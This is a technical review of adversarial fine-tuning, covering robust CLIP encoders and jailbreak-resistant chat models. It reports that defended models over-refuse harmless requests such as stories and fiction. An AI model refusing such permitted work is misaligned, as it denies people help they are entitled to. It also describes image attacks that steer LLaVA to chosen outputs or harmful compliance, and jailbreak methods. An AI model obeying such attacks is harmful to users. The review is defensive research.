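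These losses mean that the encoder's features had become less useful. Misalignment with captions can't explain them, because every task got a new linear layer. The losses were small for classification, so classification probes alone would have made the encoder look nearly undamaged. They were larger for tasks that depend on what is where in the picture, and the CityScapes score fell by a fifth.

I doubt we can assume that CLIP's features held up as well as this, because TeCoA, unlike DeACL, does not explicitly protect the original embeddings. If they did, most of CLIP's zero-shot loss would be masking. DeACL also added little real robustness, with accuracy under attacks aimed at the task itself at 2% on CIFAR-10, 3% on CIFAR-100 and 23% on STL10. An encoder that had lost enough fine detail to withstand such attacks might have lost more overall. Kowalczuk and colleagues also don't report results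 for an encoder fine-tuned in the same way without attacks, so we can't tell how much of the loss the attacks caused.

The defence in *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds a few trained tokens to DINOv2's input and, unlike adversarial fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged. Probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 83.4% to 83.1% for one size of model and from 85.5% to 84.2% for a larger one. Any loss is reversible, because removing the tokens restores the original model exactly.

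The evidence for CLIP itself is indirect. Wang and colleagues found that PMG-AFT had higher average clean and robust accuracy than weight interpolation, but they plotted only one point per method, so other mixtures of the original and fine-tuned weights might have done better. Like interpolation, the module swaps by Nie and colleagues show that the original weights can repair some of the damage, but they don't show that the fine-tuned modules still held the knowledge. *AGFT* (2026) trains CLIP to match the original model's predictions instead of class labels, to preserve the match between images and captions, and reports better clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods. Misalignment between images and captions may therefore be part of the problem, but copying the original model's predictions probably also protects the features.

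### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare three encoders: the original CLIP, a copy fine-tuned without attacks, and a TeCoA copy trained on the same images for equally long. Food101 would be a good test, because TeCoA did so much damage there. The steps would be:

1. Train linear probes on each encoder, with few labelled examples and with many.
2. Show unlabelled web pictures to the original encoder f₀ and the fine-tuned encoder f, and find the matrix M that makes M·f(x) as close as possible to f₀(x). Then repeat the zero-shot test using M·f(x).
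3. Retrain each fine-tuned encoder briefly on half of the dishes and test it on the other half. Do the same with an encoder that learned only from ImageNet, as a control.
4. Attack each repaired model, with full knowledge of the repair.

If the matrix restores accuracy to near the original CLIP's and the model stays robust, the knowledge was only masked. If accuracy stays low after the probes, the matrix and the retraining, fine-tuning erased it. It seems quite likely to me that the matrix will restore accuracy but the model will lose its robustness. TeCoA may have shrunk the features that distinguish one dish from another without removing them. The matrix would then have to magnify those features, which would also magnify the attacker's changes to them. In that case, the model would have had to lose some accuracy to become robust.

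A photo app that mistakes pizza for pie is equally wrong whether the knowledge is erased or masked, but masked knowledge is easier for the developer to restore. Computing a matrix like M takes some unlabelled pictures and very little computation. A company with a single task can instead train a probe on its own labelled examples, though it then gives up zero-shot classification. Masking matters even less when the encoder is part of a larger vision-language model whose other layers can adapt to the new embeddings. The original weights still contain the erased knowledge, but they are not robust, so the developer would have to teach it to the robust model again, using pictures that cover whatever was lost.

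## Can adversarial fine-tuning be made to preserve knowledge?

Developers can try to prevent forgetting instead of repairing it afterwards. Some methods add a term to the training loss that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original. Others replace the proxy dataset's class labels with fuller captions, or its pictures with more varied ones. The best methods lose roughly half as much clean accuracy as TeCoA, and the resulting models are about as robust or more so.

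### Tying the new model to the original

FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced, uses neither labels nor captions. If f₀ is the original image encoder and f the one in training, its loss for a picture x is

L = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

The attack searches for the permitted change to a picture that moves its embedding furthest from the one the original model gave the unaltered picture, and the update reduces that distance. Because the attack can also leave the picture unchanged, every unaltered training picture would keep exactly its old embedding if the loss reached zero. TeCoA's loss, by contrast, can be low wherever the embedding lands, as long as the right caption is clearly the closest of those in the proxy dataset.

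The theorem behind FARE bounds how far the match with any caption t can drift:

|cos(f(x), g(t)) − cos(f₀(x), g(t))| ≤ 2‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖

In the example from OpenAI's repository, the cosine for "a diagram" was 0.055 higher than the cosine for "a dog". If the embedding moves by 1% of its length, each cosine changes by at most 0.02 and the gap by at most 0.04, so the answer can't change. This is no longer guaranteed if the embedding moves by 1.4%.

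Training enforces this closeness only on images from the proxy dataset. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Clean accuracy at identifying car models fell from 77.9% to 70.5% with FARE and to 50.1% with TeCoA. On EuroSAT's satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with FARE and to 26.1% with TeCoA, so FARE did no better than TeCoA there. ImageNet contains many images of cars but very few that resemble satellite images.

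PMG-AFT, by Wang and colleagues, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two penalties on the model's output probabilities, p. With p₀ for the original model's probabilities and y for the correct class, the loss is

L = −ln p_y(x + δ) + α·KL(p(x + δ) ‖ p₀(x + δ)) + β·KL(p(x + δ) ‖ p(x))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are equal. The α penalty keeps the new model's answers close to the original model's. The β penalty makes the new model answer the same way with and without the attack. Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1 and added the penalties one at a time, using TinyImageNet as the proxy:

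| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the α penalty | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With both penalties | 55.72% | 32.04% |

Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original restored most of the lost clean accuracy. Then requiring it to be consistent under attack made it more robust but reversed some of the gain in clean accuracy.

The α penalty has an odd feature, which is that the original model also sees the attacked picture. When training starts, the two models are identical and the attack fools both, so the penalty holds the new model near a wrong answer while the main loss pushes it towards the right one. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, compare the new model's answer on the attacked picture with the original model's answer on the clean one.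 They also give more weight to pictures on which the attack is succeeding:

L = −ln p_y(x + δ) + α·(1 − p_y(x + δ))·KL(p(x + δ) ‖ p₀(x)) + β·‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x + δ)‖

If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9 under attack, the middle term gets a weight of 0.1; if the probability is 0.2, the weight is 0.8. In their tests, again with TinyImageNet, the main loss alone gave 45.58% clean and 30.39% robust accuracy. Adding the middle term raised these to 51.50% and 33.64%, and adding the last term raised them to 53.65% and 34.92%. They did not test the middle term without the weights, so we can't tell whether the weighting contributed to its gain or whether the gain came entirely from matching the original model's clean answers.

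These penalties make up for only part of the damage from a narrow proxy. Naghavian and Tavassolipour's published scores average 52.2% on the 14 datasets other than TinyImageNet itself, compared with 65.3% for the original CLIP. Accuracy on Food101 fell from 83.9% to 50.9%.

Another option is to choose a better starting point. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model that is already robust from pre-training. It trains a new output layer against attacks while the rest of the model stays frozen, then fine-tunes everything. Kumar and colleagues used the same order to protect features in ordinary fine-tuning. The method suits a developer who has a single task and a model that is already robust, which the original CLIP is not.

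### Broader pictures and fuller captions

AdvFLYP, by Xing and colleagues, changes what the model trains on. Its million web pairs are a random sample from LAION-400M, a public collection. For a batch of N pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the scaled cosine between attacked picture i and caption j. The loss is CLIP's original contrastive loss:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)) + ln(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ)) ]

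The first logarithm measures how well the model matches the picture to its caption, and the second measures how well it matches the caption to its picture. Because each picture's loss depends on the rest of the batch, the attack alters all the pictures together. With batches smaller than 256, both clean and robust accuracy were poor. Batches of 512 or 1,024 preserved more clean accuracy but gave less robustness. Xing and colleagues suggest that a strong joint alteration is harder to find for a large batch, so the model trains on easier examples.

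The full version of AdvFLYP also ties the new model to the old one. It has an output penalty like PMG-AFT's and a feature penalty. If u is an embedding scaled to length 1, the feature penalty for each picture is

‖u(x + δ) − u₀(x + δ)‖ + ‖u(x + δ) − u(x)‖

Another experiment helps separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures. Xing and colleagues had a vision-language model describe every picture in ImageNet's training set in up to 50 words, then trained CLIP on these descriptions with the contrastive loss and both penalties. Average robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.93%, close to the 37.74% they got with web pairs and well above PMG-AFT's 33.89%. With a single caption per class, the contrastive loss and the output penalty gave only 33.33%. So most of the gain in robustness seems to come from giving each picture its own description, and little from the web pictures.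 The comparison covers only robustness, and web pictures may matter more for clean accuracy.

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, had already combined such descriptions with FARE. Their method, QT-AFT, uses the loss

L = ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² − λ·ln(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ))

with λ set to 10. The first term is FARE's, and the second matches the attacked picture with a description of about 50 words. They fine-tuned a medium-sized CLIP, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet at 4/255 and tested it with AutoAttack at the same budget on 16 other datasets. QT-AFT scored 51.6% clean and 25.8% robust, compared with 50.3% and 22.4% for FARE. When they replaced the descriptions with class labels, the scores fell to 49.7% and 23.3%.

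They also edited the descriptions to find out which words help. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy to 24.3%, and they conclude that words for colour, shape and size make the model more robust. But descriptions reduced to a list of nouns gave 25.6%, almost the same as the full text. It may be enough that the description names everything in the picture, while a class label names only one object. AutoAttack is slow, so they tested only 1,000 pictures per dataset, and differences of less than a point could be chance.

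Semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning, or SAFT, follows from the discovery by Zhang and colleagues that attacks on the phrase "a photo of a dog" often fail against fuller descriptions of a dog. A language model writes several descriptions of each class, and a filter keeps the five that CLIP's text encoder places closest to the class name, to remove any that are false. The attack then lowers the picture's average cosine with all five, and training raises it again:

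L = −(1/5) Σₖ cos(f(x + δ), g(tₖ))

Without the filter, average robust accuracy was 1.7 points lower and clean accuracy 0.8 points lower. SAFT's descriptions apply to the whole class, so unlike QT-AFT, it gives the model no information about what else is in a particular picture.

### The methods side by side

Published scores for these methods vary so much that comparing them across papers is risky. With TinyImageNet as the proxy, PMG-AFT's clean accuracy on Food101 is 66.4% according to Wang and colleagues, 37.5% in results that Naghavian and Tavassolipour reprint from an earlier paper, and 28.8% according to Zhang and colleagues.

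The comparison by Xing and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained every method on the smallest common version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, using either ImageNet or a million web pairs, and tested all of them on the same 14 datasets, none of which they had used for training. These are the averages, with AutoAttack at 1/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
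|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% | – |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% | 10.7 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% | 7.8 |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% | 2.6 |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.27% | 34.94% | 7.8 |
| AdvFLYP, output penalty | 53.86% | 37.40% | 8.2 |
| AdvFLYP, feature penalty | 57.50% | 35.01% | 4.5 |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.84% | 37.74% | 6.2 |

The team that invented AdvFLYP ran this comparison and may have tuned its own method more carefully than the others. Even so, TeCoA does worse on both measures than PMG-AFT and every version of AdvFLYP, so developers have little reason to use it.

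AdvFLYP's feature penalty added 3.2 points of clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness. Its output penalty added 2.5 points of robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. For a developer who mainly wants to preserve what CLIP learned in pre-training, the version with only the feature penalty is the best of these versions, though Xing and colleagues present the one with both penalties as their main method.

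The same penalties had different effects when Xing and colleagues added them to TeCoA. The output penalty raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points and robust accuracy by 1.7, and the feature penalty raised each by about a point. They attribute the difference to noise in web captions. Attacking the match between pictures and noisy captions, they argue, distorts the embeddings more than attacking class labels does, so a feature penalty has more distortion to prevent in AdvFLYP. Attacks do move the embeddings much less after AdvFLYP training. On 256 ImageNet pictures, an attack rotated the original CLIP's embeddings by about 34 degrees on average, compared with about 7 degrees for plain AdvFLYP and 6 for AdvFLYP with both penalties.

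### Why FARE keeps more and defends less

FARE lost only 2.6 points of clean accuracy in the table, but its AutoAttack accuracy was 11 points below TeCoA's. Its loss function penalizes shifts equally in every direction. For classification, only shifts that bring a wrong caption closer than the right one matter, and the attacker aims for those.

Suppose a picture of pizza has a cosine of 0.25 with the pizza caption and 0.22 with the pie caption, and that after fine-tuning an attacker can still change the gap between them by 0.04. FARE is designed to keep both cosines where they were, so the gap remains 0.03 and the attack succeeds even though the embedding has barely moved. TeCoA can widen the gap to 0.06, which makes the same attack fail. But TeCoA widens gaps only between the captions in its proxy dataset, and this moves embeddings away from the positions that work for other tasks.

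Waseda and colleagues compared the training attacks of FARE and TeCoA on 10,000 ImageNet images, using the original CLIP. The average cosine similarity between an image and its class caption was 0.285 before any attack, 0.170 after FARE's attack and 0.120 after TeCoA's, although FARE's attack moved the image embedding much further from its starting point. FARE therefore trains the model against large shifts that are only partly directed at the image's match with its caption, whereas the attacks used for testing target that match directly.

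However, FARE's weakness in the table also depends on how Xing and colleagues trained it, using two-step attacks at 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten-step attacks, larger budgets and a larger encoder. When they trained at 2/255 and tested at the same budget with the first two attacks in AutoAttack, FARE and TeCoA had similar robust accuracy, averaging 43.1% and 43.6% on 13 datasets, but FARE had higher clean accuracy, at 67.0% against 60.0%. In tests by Waseda and colleagues at 4/255, FARE also matched TeCoA's robustness (22.4% against 21.8%) and was seven points more accurate on clean images.

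Comparing methods at the same training budget can therefore mislead. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE model trained at 4/255 beat their TeCoA model trained at 2/255 both on clean images (61.1% vs. 60.0%) and under attacks of 2/255 (45.9% vs. 43.6%), though about a third of the robustness gap comes from PCAM, where robust scores near 50% mean little. A developer who finds FARE not robust enough at one budget can train it against stronger attacks and may still lose less clean accuracy than with TeCoA.

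### A defence that failed under AutoAttack

The table leaves out one well-known method, because researchers disagree about whether it works at all. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness*, noticed that attacks shift CLIP's attention from the object to the background. For each region of a picture, they multiply the region's features by the embedding of the correct caption, which gives a map A of where the picture matches the words. Their method, TGA-ZSR, adds two penalties to TeCoA's loss:

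L = −ln p_y(x + δ) + α·‖A(x + δ) − A₀(x)‖ + β·‖A(x) − A₀(x)‖

A₀ is the original model's attention map. The first penalty keeps attention in place when images are attacked, and the second does the same for clean images.

Xing and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet and tested it with three attacks at 1/255. Its accuracy was 37.93% under ten-step PGD and 38.24% under CW, a similar attack with a different loss. Under AutoAttack it was 0.07%, almost the same as the original CLIP. None of the other fine-tuned models lost more than about 2.5 points from the weakest attack to the strongest. When a defence withstands PGD but fails under AutoAttack, the usual reason is that its gradients are a poor guide for the simpler attack. The scores for AutoAttack's four component attacks would show which of them broke the model.

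Other papers contradict this result. Naghavian and Tavassolipour reprint 31.63% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at 1/255, which they attribute to Yu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues report 28.89%. Both figures are for models fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, so the choice of proxy might explain the contradiction. But Waseda and colleagues used ImageNet and still measured 10.3% at 4/255, where Xing and colleagues measured 0.02%. The models differed in size and training budget, and one of the test programs may contain an error. TGA-ZSR's robustness will remain unknown until someone runs the same saved model through both programs.

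The dispute also affects SAFT, because Zhang and colleagues built it on TGA-ZSR's loss. In their tests, SAFT beat TGA-ZSR by 7.5 points under CW and 3.9 under 100-step PGD, but by only 1.2 under AutoAttack. They also report that a version fine-tuned on ImageNet kept 63.7% clean accuracy on 15 other datasets, nearly nine points more than PMG-AFT, with comparable robustness. If that robustness is real, this is one of the best results so far, but given the dispute, another team should confirm it with AutoAttack first.

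Robustness should be judged by a model's lowest score under any attack, but Xing and colleagues also average the scores from the three attacks. TGA-ZSR has a higher average (25.41%) than FARE (22.08%), even though AutoAttack reduces TGA-ZSR's score to almost zero and leaves FARE with 20.97%. Adding steps to a crude attack also doesn't make it as good a test as a better attack. Naghavian and Tavassolipour ran PGD for 100 steps, with a step size equal to the whole perturbation budget. If such an attack starts from the original image, each pixel value can only stay unchanged or sit at one edge of the permitted range, no matter how many steps the attack takes.

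### Robust encoders inside larger models

Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder to process pictures. LLaVA, for example, passes the encoder's output through a small connecting layer to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with robust versions without retraining the rest of the model. The table shows scores on unaltered pictures and, after the slash, under attacks of 2/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures similarity to human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other two columns are percentages.

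| Encoder and training budget | Captions (COCO) | Questions about pictures (VQAv2) | Questions about text in pictures (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 | 74.5 / 2.9 | 37.1 / 0.5 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 / 44.2 | 66.9 / 33.8 | 24.1 / 12.1 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 / 53.6 | 71.7 / 34.9 | 31.9 / 14.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 / 57.1 | 68.3 / 40.7 | 27.6 / 15.8 |

With an encoder trained by FARE at 2/255, LLaVA lost about 5% of its caption score, 4% of its accuracy on general questions and 14% of its accuracy on questions about text. At 4/255, the loss on text questions was 26%. Reading small text depends on fine detail, which robust encoders are less sensitive to.

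TeCoA did more damage than FARE everywhere. One reason is that TeCoA trains on cosines, which ignore the length of an embedding. If fine-tuning doubled the length of some embeddings, CLIP's zero-shot answers would stay the same, but LLaVA's connecting layer would receive numbers twice as large as those it was trained on. FARE penalises changes in length as well as direction. Part of the damage from TeCoA is therefore probably masking, and Schlarmann and colleagues expect that retraining the connecting layer would fix the length problem.

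FARE and TeCoA, both trained at 2/255, also lowered LLaVA's scores on tests of object hallucination and science knowledge. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the score fell from 84.5 to 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA. Accuracy on science questions with pictures fell from 64.5% to 63.4% with FARE and 61.1% with TeCoA.

A robust encoder stops some attacks almost completely. Schlarmann and colleagues altered pictures by at most 4/255 to try to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks. With the original encoder, they succeeded on all 25 pictures for every sentence. With FARE trained at 2/255 they succeeded 2% of the time, and with FARE trained at 4/255 they never did. They ran each attack for 10,000 steps. Attacks of 500 steps were much less successful, so a shorter test would have made the undefended model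 look safer than it is.

They also used altered pictures to try to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. At a budget of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 requests using the original encoder and 15 using FARE. It complied with 12 or 13 without an attack, so the robust encoder prevented most of the increase in compliance. They call these results preliminary because stronger attacks of this kind may follow.

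Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, argue that FARE is still too weak against attacks that target the match between pictures and text. Their method, DAFT, adds a caption term to FARE's loss, as QT-AFT does, but compares each attacked picture with only two captions, its own and the most similar other caption in the batch. They report that DAFT is more robust than earlier methods on classification, captioning and question answering. In one of their examples, LLaVA with a FARE encoder describes an attacked picture of a crane as a giraffe in front of a building, while with a DAFT encoder it describes a crane lifting concrete.

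### How much of the loss is avoidable?

If one method keeps more clean accuracy than another and is at least as robust, the other method's extra loss was avoidable. In the comparison by Xing and colleagues, TeCoA lost 10.7 points of clean accuracy. AdvFLYP with the feature penalty lost 4.5 and was nearly three points more robust, so at least 58% of TeCoA's loss was avoidable. In the comparison by Schlarmann and colleagues at 2/255, TeCoA lost 13.1 points and FARE lost 6.1, with almost the same robustness, so about 53% was avoidable. The share is probably much higher with TinyImageNet as the proxy, because TeCoA then lost 22.3 points on the same 14 datasets.

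These are minimum figures, and some of the remaining loss also looks avoidable. EuroSAT accounts for almost half of FARE's 6.1-point loss, and including satellite images in the training data would probably have prevented much of that. Increasing AdvFLYP's training data from 100,000 to a million web pairs raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 6, and Xing and colleagues expect both to keep rising with more data.

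Another part of the loss does seem to come from robustness itself. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE at two perturbation budgets, 2/255 and 4/255. The larger budget raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 20.5% to 32.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 67.0% to 61.1%. Both runs used the same images and tied the model to the original in the same way, so only the larger budget can explain the extra loss, though a better method might reduce it.

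The small losses in the main table therefore come with little protection. AdvFLYP with both penalties keeps 37.74% accuracy against AutoAttack at 1/255, but only 20.35% at 2/255 and 3.98% at 4/255. FARE needs no labels, so a developer could run it on millions of varied web images at the larger perturbation budgets. That would show how much of the loss at 4/255 comes from ImageNet's narrow range of images and how much from robustness itself.

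## Does the same thing happen in language models?

Chat models seem to lose less knowledge in adversarial fine-tuning than CLIP does. In most published tests, their scores on questions about facts and reasoning fall by a few points at most, but many of them begin to refuse harmless requests. The claim that adversarial fine-tuning makes language models forget predates today's chat models and rests on experiments with small text classifiers.

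### The argument from 2021

*How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that were usually fine-tuned to classify text. The attacker swaps words for near-synonyms until the model misclassifies the text. After ordinary fine-tuning to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, BERT classified only 38.1% of reviews correctly under one such attack.

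They argued that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget more of what it learned in pre-training, and that this forgetting does more harm. The model forgets more because attacked text is unlike pre-training text, so the model has to change more to handle it, and because training takes several times as many steps. The forgetting does more harm because adversarial training overfits easily, and the general language features learned in pre-training help a model handle reworded text.

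Their remedy was robust informative fine-tuning, or RIFT. Let Y be the correct label, T the features that the original model computes from a text, and S the features from the model in training. Ordinary fine-tuning only makes S informative about Y. RIFT makes it informative about Y and T together:

I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A classification loss takes care of the first term, with a penalty for changing the answer under attack. The second term is hard to compute, so RIFT uses a contrastive loss that gives a lower bound on it. For N texts with the same label, the loss is

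L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln[ exp(s(Ŝᵢ, Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(Ŝᵢ, Tⱼ)) ]

where Ŝᵢ holds the new model's features for the attacked version of text i, and s is a learned similarity score. The loss is low if the features of an attacked review are enough to pick out the original model's features for the same review from among the N. Since all N reviews have the same label, the label is no help, and the new model has to keep other information about the text. The original model sees only unaltered text, as in FARE.

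On film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack was 77.2% with RIFT, compared with 74.8% with standard adversarial fine-tuning. RIFT also raised RoBERTa's accuracy under attack from 70.3% to 73.5%. BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews barely changed, from 78.1% to 78.3%. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, RIFT raised BERT's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points under attack and 1.0 on unaltered text.

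These results show that the original model's features are useful for robust classification. They are weak evidence that adversarial fine-tuning destroys general knowledge, because Dong and colleagues tested the models only on the task they had just been trained for. Their direct evidence of forgetting was that the weights moved further from their original values as training went on, and further still when training gave robustness more importance. But penalising this distance slightly lowered accuracy under the same attack for both models on both tasks, which suggests that distance is a poor guide to forgetting here, as it is for CLIP.

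### Small perturbations that helped

Around the same time, other researchers were using adversarial training to make language models better at ordinary tasks. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. SMART and FreeLB, two methods from 2020, shift these embeddings slightly during fine-tuning, in a direction chosen to disrupt the model's output. SMART penalises any resulting change in the output, while FreeLB trains the model to give the right answer despite the shift. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) cites SMART as evidence that such training can improve generalisation.

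A third method, R3F, does without an attacker. Aghajanyan and colleagues introduced it in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020). It adds small random noise z to the embeddings and penalises the difference between the outputs with and without noise:

L = task loss + λ·[ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + z)) + KL(p(x + z) ‖ p(x)) ]

Aghajanyan and colleagues also tested what the fine-tuned models retained. They froze each model and trained simple classifiers for other tasks on its features. The classifiers worked better after R3F than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is a more direct test of preserved knowledge than anything in the RIFT paper.

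The two lines of work are compatible because they require very different amounts of robustness. A tiny shift in an embedding doesn't turn one word into another, so a model loses very little by ignoring it, while the synonym attacks of Dong and colleagues can use any of about 6¹⁰⁸ (roughly 10⁸⁴) versions of an average film review. Small perturbations can also reduce overfitting when training data is scarce, which fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training sometimes improves image classifiers trained on few examples.

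### How developers harden chat models

Adversarial training of a chat model usually aims only to make it refuse harmful requests, even when someone has worded them to get around its refusals (a jailbreak). Searching for jailbreaks during training is slow because text changes only in whole tokens. An early method, R2D2, needed 2,570 passes through the model to produce one attack. Xhonneux and colleagues attack the embeddings instead, which takes 20 passes, and their whole training procedure needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

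Their main method, CAT, uses a loss with three parts. For a harmful prompt x, an attack δ on its embeddings and an ordinary prompt u, it is (leaving out the weights on each part)

L = −ln p(refusal | x + δ) + ln p(harmful answer | x + δ) − ln p(good answer | u)

The first two parts make a refusal more likely under attack and a harmful answer less likely. The last part is ordinary training on ordinary conversations, which make up seven of every eight training examples. R2D2's developers had found that without this part the model could end up refusing everything. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also credits it with keeping the model useful.

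Latent adversarial training applies the attack deeper inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shifts the model's internal activations at four depths towards a harmful answer, then trains it to refuse anyway. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, a KL penalty protected ordinary behaviour by keeping the model's answers on harmless conversations close to the original model's. This generally worked better than mixing in ordinary training. The penalty uses the same idea as the output penalties that preserved some of CLIP's accuracy.

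### Changes in knowledge and reasoning

After CAT, the five models Xhonneux and colleagues tested lost between 0.2 and 3.6 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Gemma-2B fell from 38.9% to 38.3%, and Mistral-7B from 54.3% to 50.7%. By comparison, CLIP lost between a sixth and a third of its average accuracy after TeCoA.

The models' conversational ability declined more. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores a model's answers out of 10, Gemma's score fell from 5.76 to 4.64 and Zephyr-7B's from 7.28 to 5.51. Refusals don't seem to explain Gemma's drop, since it still answered all 40 harmless requests in a separate test. Its answers had become worse, at least by the judge's standards.

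Two experiments test whether the attacks cause the losses, and their results conflict. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests without any attacks, and its MMLU score barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.9%. The score of a copy trained with attacks on its embeddings and activations fell to 61.3%. But when Xhonneux and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini with their second method, CAPO, it lost 2.2 points with attacks and 4.1 without. For CLIP, by contrast, attacks made the loss larger in every direct comparison.

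*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on the same models. MixAT combines attacks on the words with attacks on the embeddings. DAT, the paper's own method, uses another language model to write many varied harmful prompts and then attacks their embeddings. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The last column shows how many of 100 harmful behaviours at least one attack could still produce.

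| Model and training | MMLU | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful behaviours produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 63.8% | 66.0% | 100 |
| CAT | 63.7% | 46.4% | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 61.9% | 44.4% | 94 |
| MixAT | 61.2% | 45.6% | 77 |
| DAT | 63.9% | 46.4% | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 78.9% | 74.8% | 100 |
| CAT | 78.7% | 54.4% | 93 |
| MixAT | 77.8% | 38.8% | 75 |
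| DAT | 77.3% | 46.4% | 18 |

No model lost more than 2.6 points on MMLU, but the share of the harmless prompts that each answered fell by about 20 to 36 points. MMLU doesn't capture all of the damage. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, latent adversarial training lowered Llama's score by 4.5 points, and DAT lowered Qwen's by 3.5.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern. After latent adversarial training, Llama-3-8B refused 38.4% of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, up from 10.0%. Its average score on three tests of science, mathematics and truthfulness fell only from 63.9% to 61.9%. Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell further, from 79.4% to 75.1%, while its refusals rose from 5.6% to 21.5%.

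Some of this damage was avoidable. Chen and colleagues train against many different shifts in the activations at once, whereas earlier methods used one at a time. Their version of Llama-3-8B refused 19.5% of the harmless prompts and scored 63.1%. Their method was more robust than standard latent adversarial training in 20 of 21 comparisons across three models and seven kinds of attack. However, their training data included harmless prompts from the same collection as the refusal test, so the models may refuse unfamiliar kinds of borderline requests more often.

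### Lost knowledge or excessive refusal?

Excessive refusal, or over-refusal, happens when a model's refusals spread from harmful requests to harmless ones, as *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) explains. It can look like forgetting in a test score. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, its score is

(1 − r) · a

A model that would answer 60% of questions correctly, but refuses a tenth of them at random, scores 54%. The six-point drop reflects masked ability, since the model still has the knowledge. Testers can distinguish this from lost knowledge by counting refusals and calculating accuracy only on the questions the model answered.

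The way testers present the questions also affects the results. Standard versions of MMLU leave out the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat, and models rarely refuse without it. Xhonneux and colleagues put the formatting back and asked 5,700 MMLU questions. The original Zephyr-7B refused none of them, a version trained with CAT refused 217, and one trained with R2D2 refused 308. Almost none of these refusals would have occurred on the standard test, so they can't explain the 3.6 points that Zephyr lost on it. That loss probably reflects a real decline.

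The R2D2 model is a clear case of masking. It scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly better than the ordinary Zephyr, but answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but responded to "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had kept the ability to write stories. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly phrased as commands, and it had learned to associate that phrasing with harm.

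Training against more varied attacks can teach a model subtler versions of this habit. *CHASE* (2026) trained a model against jailbreaks that another model discovered through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The defended model answered more than 60% of harmless prompts in the factual categories of XSTest but refused more than 70% of those involving figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories. Jailbreaks often use fictional settings, so the model had learned a rule that works against attackers but also blocks people writing fiction.

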